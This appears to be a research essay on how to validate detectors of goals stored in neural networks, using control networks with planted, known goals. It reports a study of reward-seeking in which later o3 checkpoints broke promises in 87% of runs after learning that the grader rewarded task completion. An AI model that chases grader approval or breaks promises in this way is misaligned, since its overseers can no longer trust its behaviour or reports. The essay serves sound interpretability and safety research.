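A preference and an association are hard to tell apart, since a preference for keys would also have to come from training. A consistent trade-off between the key and extra steps would distinguish a preference. The published results fit all three explanations, but the wording is the easiest to test, so it makes sense to rule it out before attributing a preference to the model.

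A language-model agent that goes wherever its prompt tells it to go has shown that it can use the prompt. It may also have its own preferences, but they won't be visible on any task where acting on them would lead to the same moves. The same problem arises with a small pathfinding transformer.

### Why a detector needs networks whose goals are known

If a detector for stored goals finds nothing in a network that nobody understands, the network may have no stored goal or the detector may be poor. The probes in *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* left this kind of doubt. If the detector finds something, it may have picked up a correlate of the goal, such as the next move.

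Bayes' rule shows what is missing. When a detector gives a positive result, written +, the odds that the network has a stored goal become

$$\frac{P(\text{goal} \mid +)}{P(\text{no goal} \mid +)} = \frac{P(+ \mid \text{goal})}{P(+ \mid \text{no goal})} \times \frac{P(\text{goal})}{P(\text{no goal})}$$

If the detector responds to 90 out of 100 networks with a stored goal and 30 out of 100 without one, a positive result triples the odds that a network has a stored goal. If it responds to 90 out of 100 in both groups, a positive result leaves those odds unchanged. Researchers can estimate these rates only on networks whose status they already know, so validation needs some networks deliberately trained to store a goal and some without one.

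#### A detector that failed its first test

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how far a language model adjusts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs in training. Whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, the two cues agree, and a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend.

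The model was trained on invented documents to change its beliefs and create a conflict. For example, the documents might describe a grader that prefers one way of writing Python lists. If the model then used that style more, this seemed to show that it was following the grader.

They tried the method on three models that they had trained to please a known target (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). The method couldn't tell the models apart, because each shifted by roughly the same amount whichever party the documents described. The models' written reasoning showed why. A model trained to please the leadership had read that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style.

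The researchers then put two parties in direct conflict. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred style *f* and the other party preferred the opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. They measured

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f) - R(\text{other party wants } f)$$

where *R* is how often each copy used style *f*. (Their main figures use log-odds, so that styles which are very common or very rare remain comparable.) On short Python tasks, the gap pointed to the right target for all three models. For the grader-pleasing model set against users, it was 81 percentage points.

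The improved method still gave a puzzling result for the model trained to please users, whose behaviour leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this more to the model than to the method, because the original model already favoured the grader and separate checks had shown that the user-trained model learned its target least well. That is plausible, and the model did favour users more than the original had. But the result also shows that a planted goal needs an independent check. Without one, a researcher can explain away any failure of the detector by saying that the goal was never properly planted.

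They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training. A late version broke a promise in 87% of runs after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 9% after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. These results would be much weaker evidence of growing sensitivity to the grader without the earlier tests.

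#### Controls for a pathfinding detector

The procedure for training the three models could also work for pathfinding. The researchers told a model in its prompt whom to please and kept the runs in which it did so. They then removed the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning without mentioning it, and trained on the results. This moves a goal from the prompt into the weights. On graphs, one could collect a redirecting model's correct paths to E, delete the goal token from each prompt, and train the model on the edited examples.

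Other networks with known goals already exist. Brown and Young trained 298 maze agents on 190 combinations of goals and distractors (visible objects that earn no reward), and released their code and data. Researchers could test a goal detector by checking whether it predicts an agent's recorded choices. However, each agent was trained with only one random seed, and an agent doesn't always choose the object it was trained on, so the recorded choices are a better standard than the training history.

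Knowing what a network has learned also helps in interpreting a detector's failure. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from their classifiers' failure on small networks that goals are not directly encoded. But they knew that the networks had learned two different tasks, so the classifiers may equally have been at fault. Each task was to separate points drawn from a different pair of bell-shaped distributions, so running each network on points from both pairs would probably have shown which task it had learned.

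Hand-built networks offer even more certainty. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends them for testing explanations because the people who set the weights know how the network works. Ma and Sojoudi's look-ahead network could serve as a control for separate goal storage, since it keeps the goal apart from the graph until its last layer. However, a method that works on tidy, hand-set weights may fail on trained ones.

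Deliberately trained networks can be unusual too. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a test model should reliably show the planted behaviour, keep its general abilities, and have outputs and activations that look natural. For two of the earlier projects it reviews, it records only how often the planted behaviour appeared. If planting a goal leaves an obvious trace in the activations, a detector may learn to find that trace and so miss a goal that arose in ordinary training.

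A pathfinding study could test a detector of stored goals by training the same goal, E, into two networks in different ways. The first would train on paths to E from the start. The second would learn to reach whichever goal it was given, then train on E alone. A third network would train only on random goals, and a fourth would start the same way as the second but then continue on random goals for as long as the second trained on E. A good detector should report E for the first two networks and nothing for the others. If it reports E only for the second, it may be detecting the order of training. If it also responds to the fourth, it is probably detecting the extra training.
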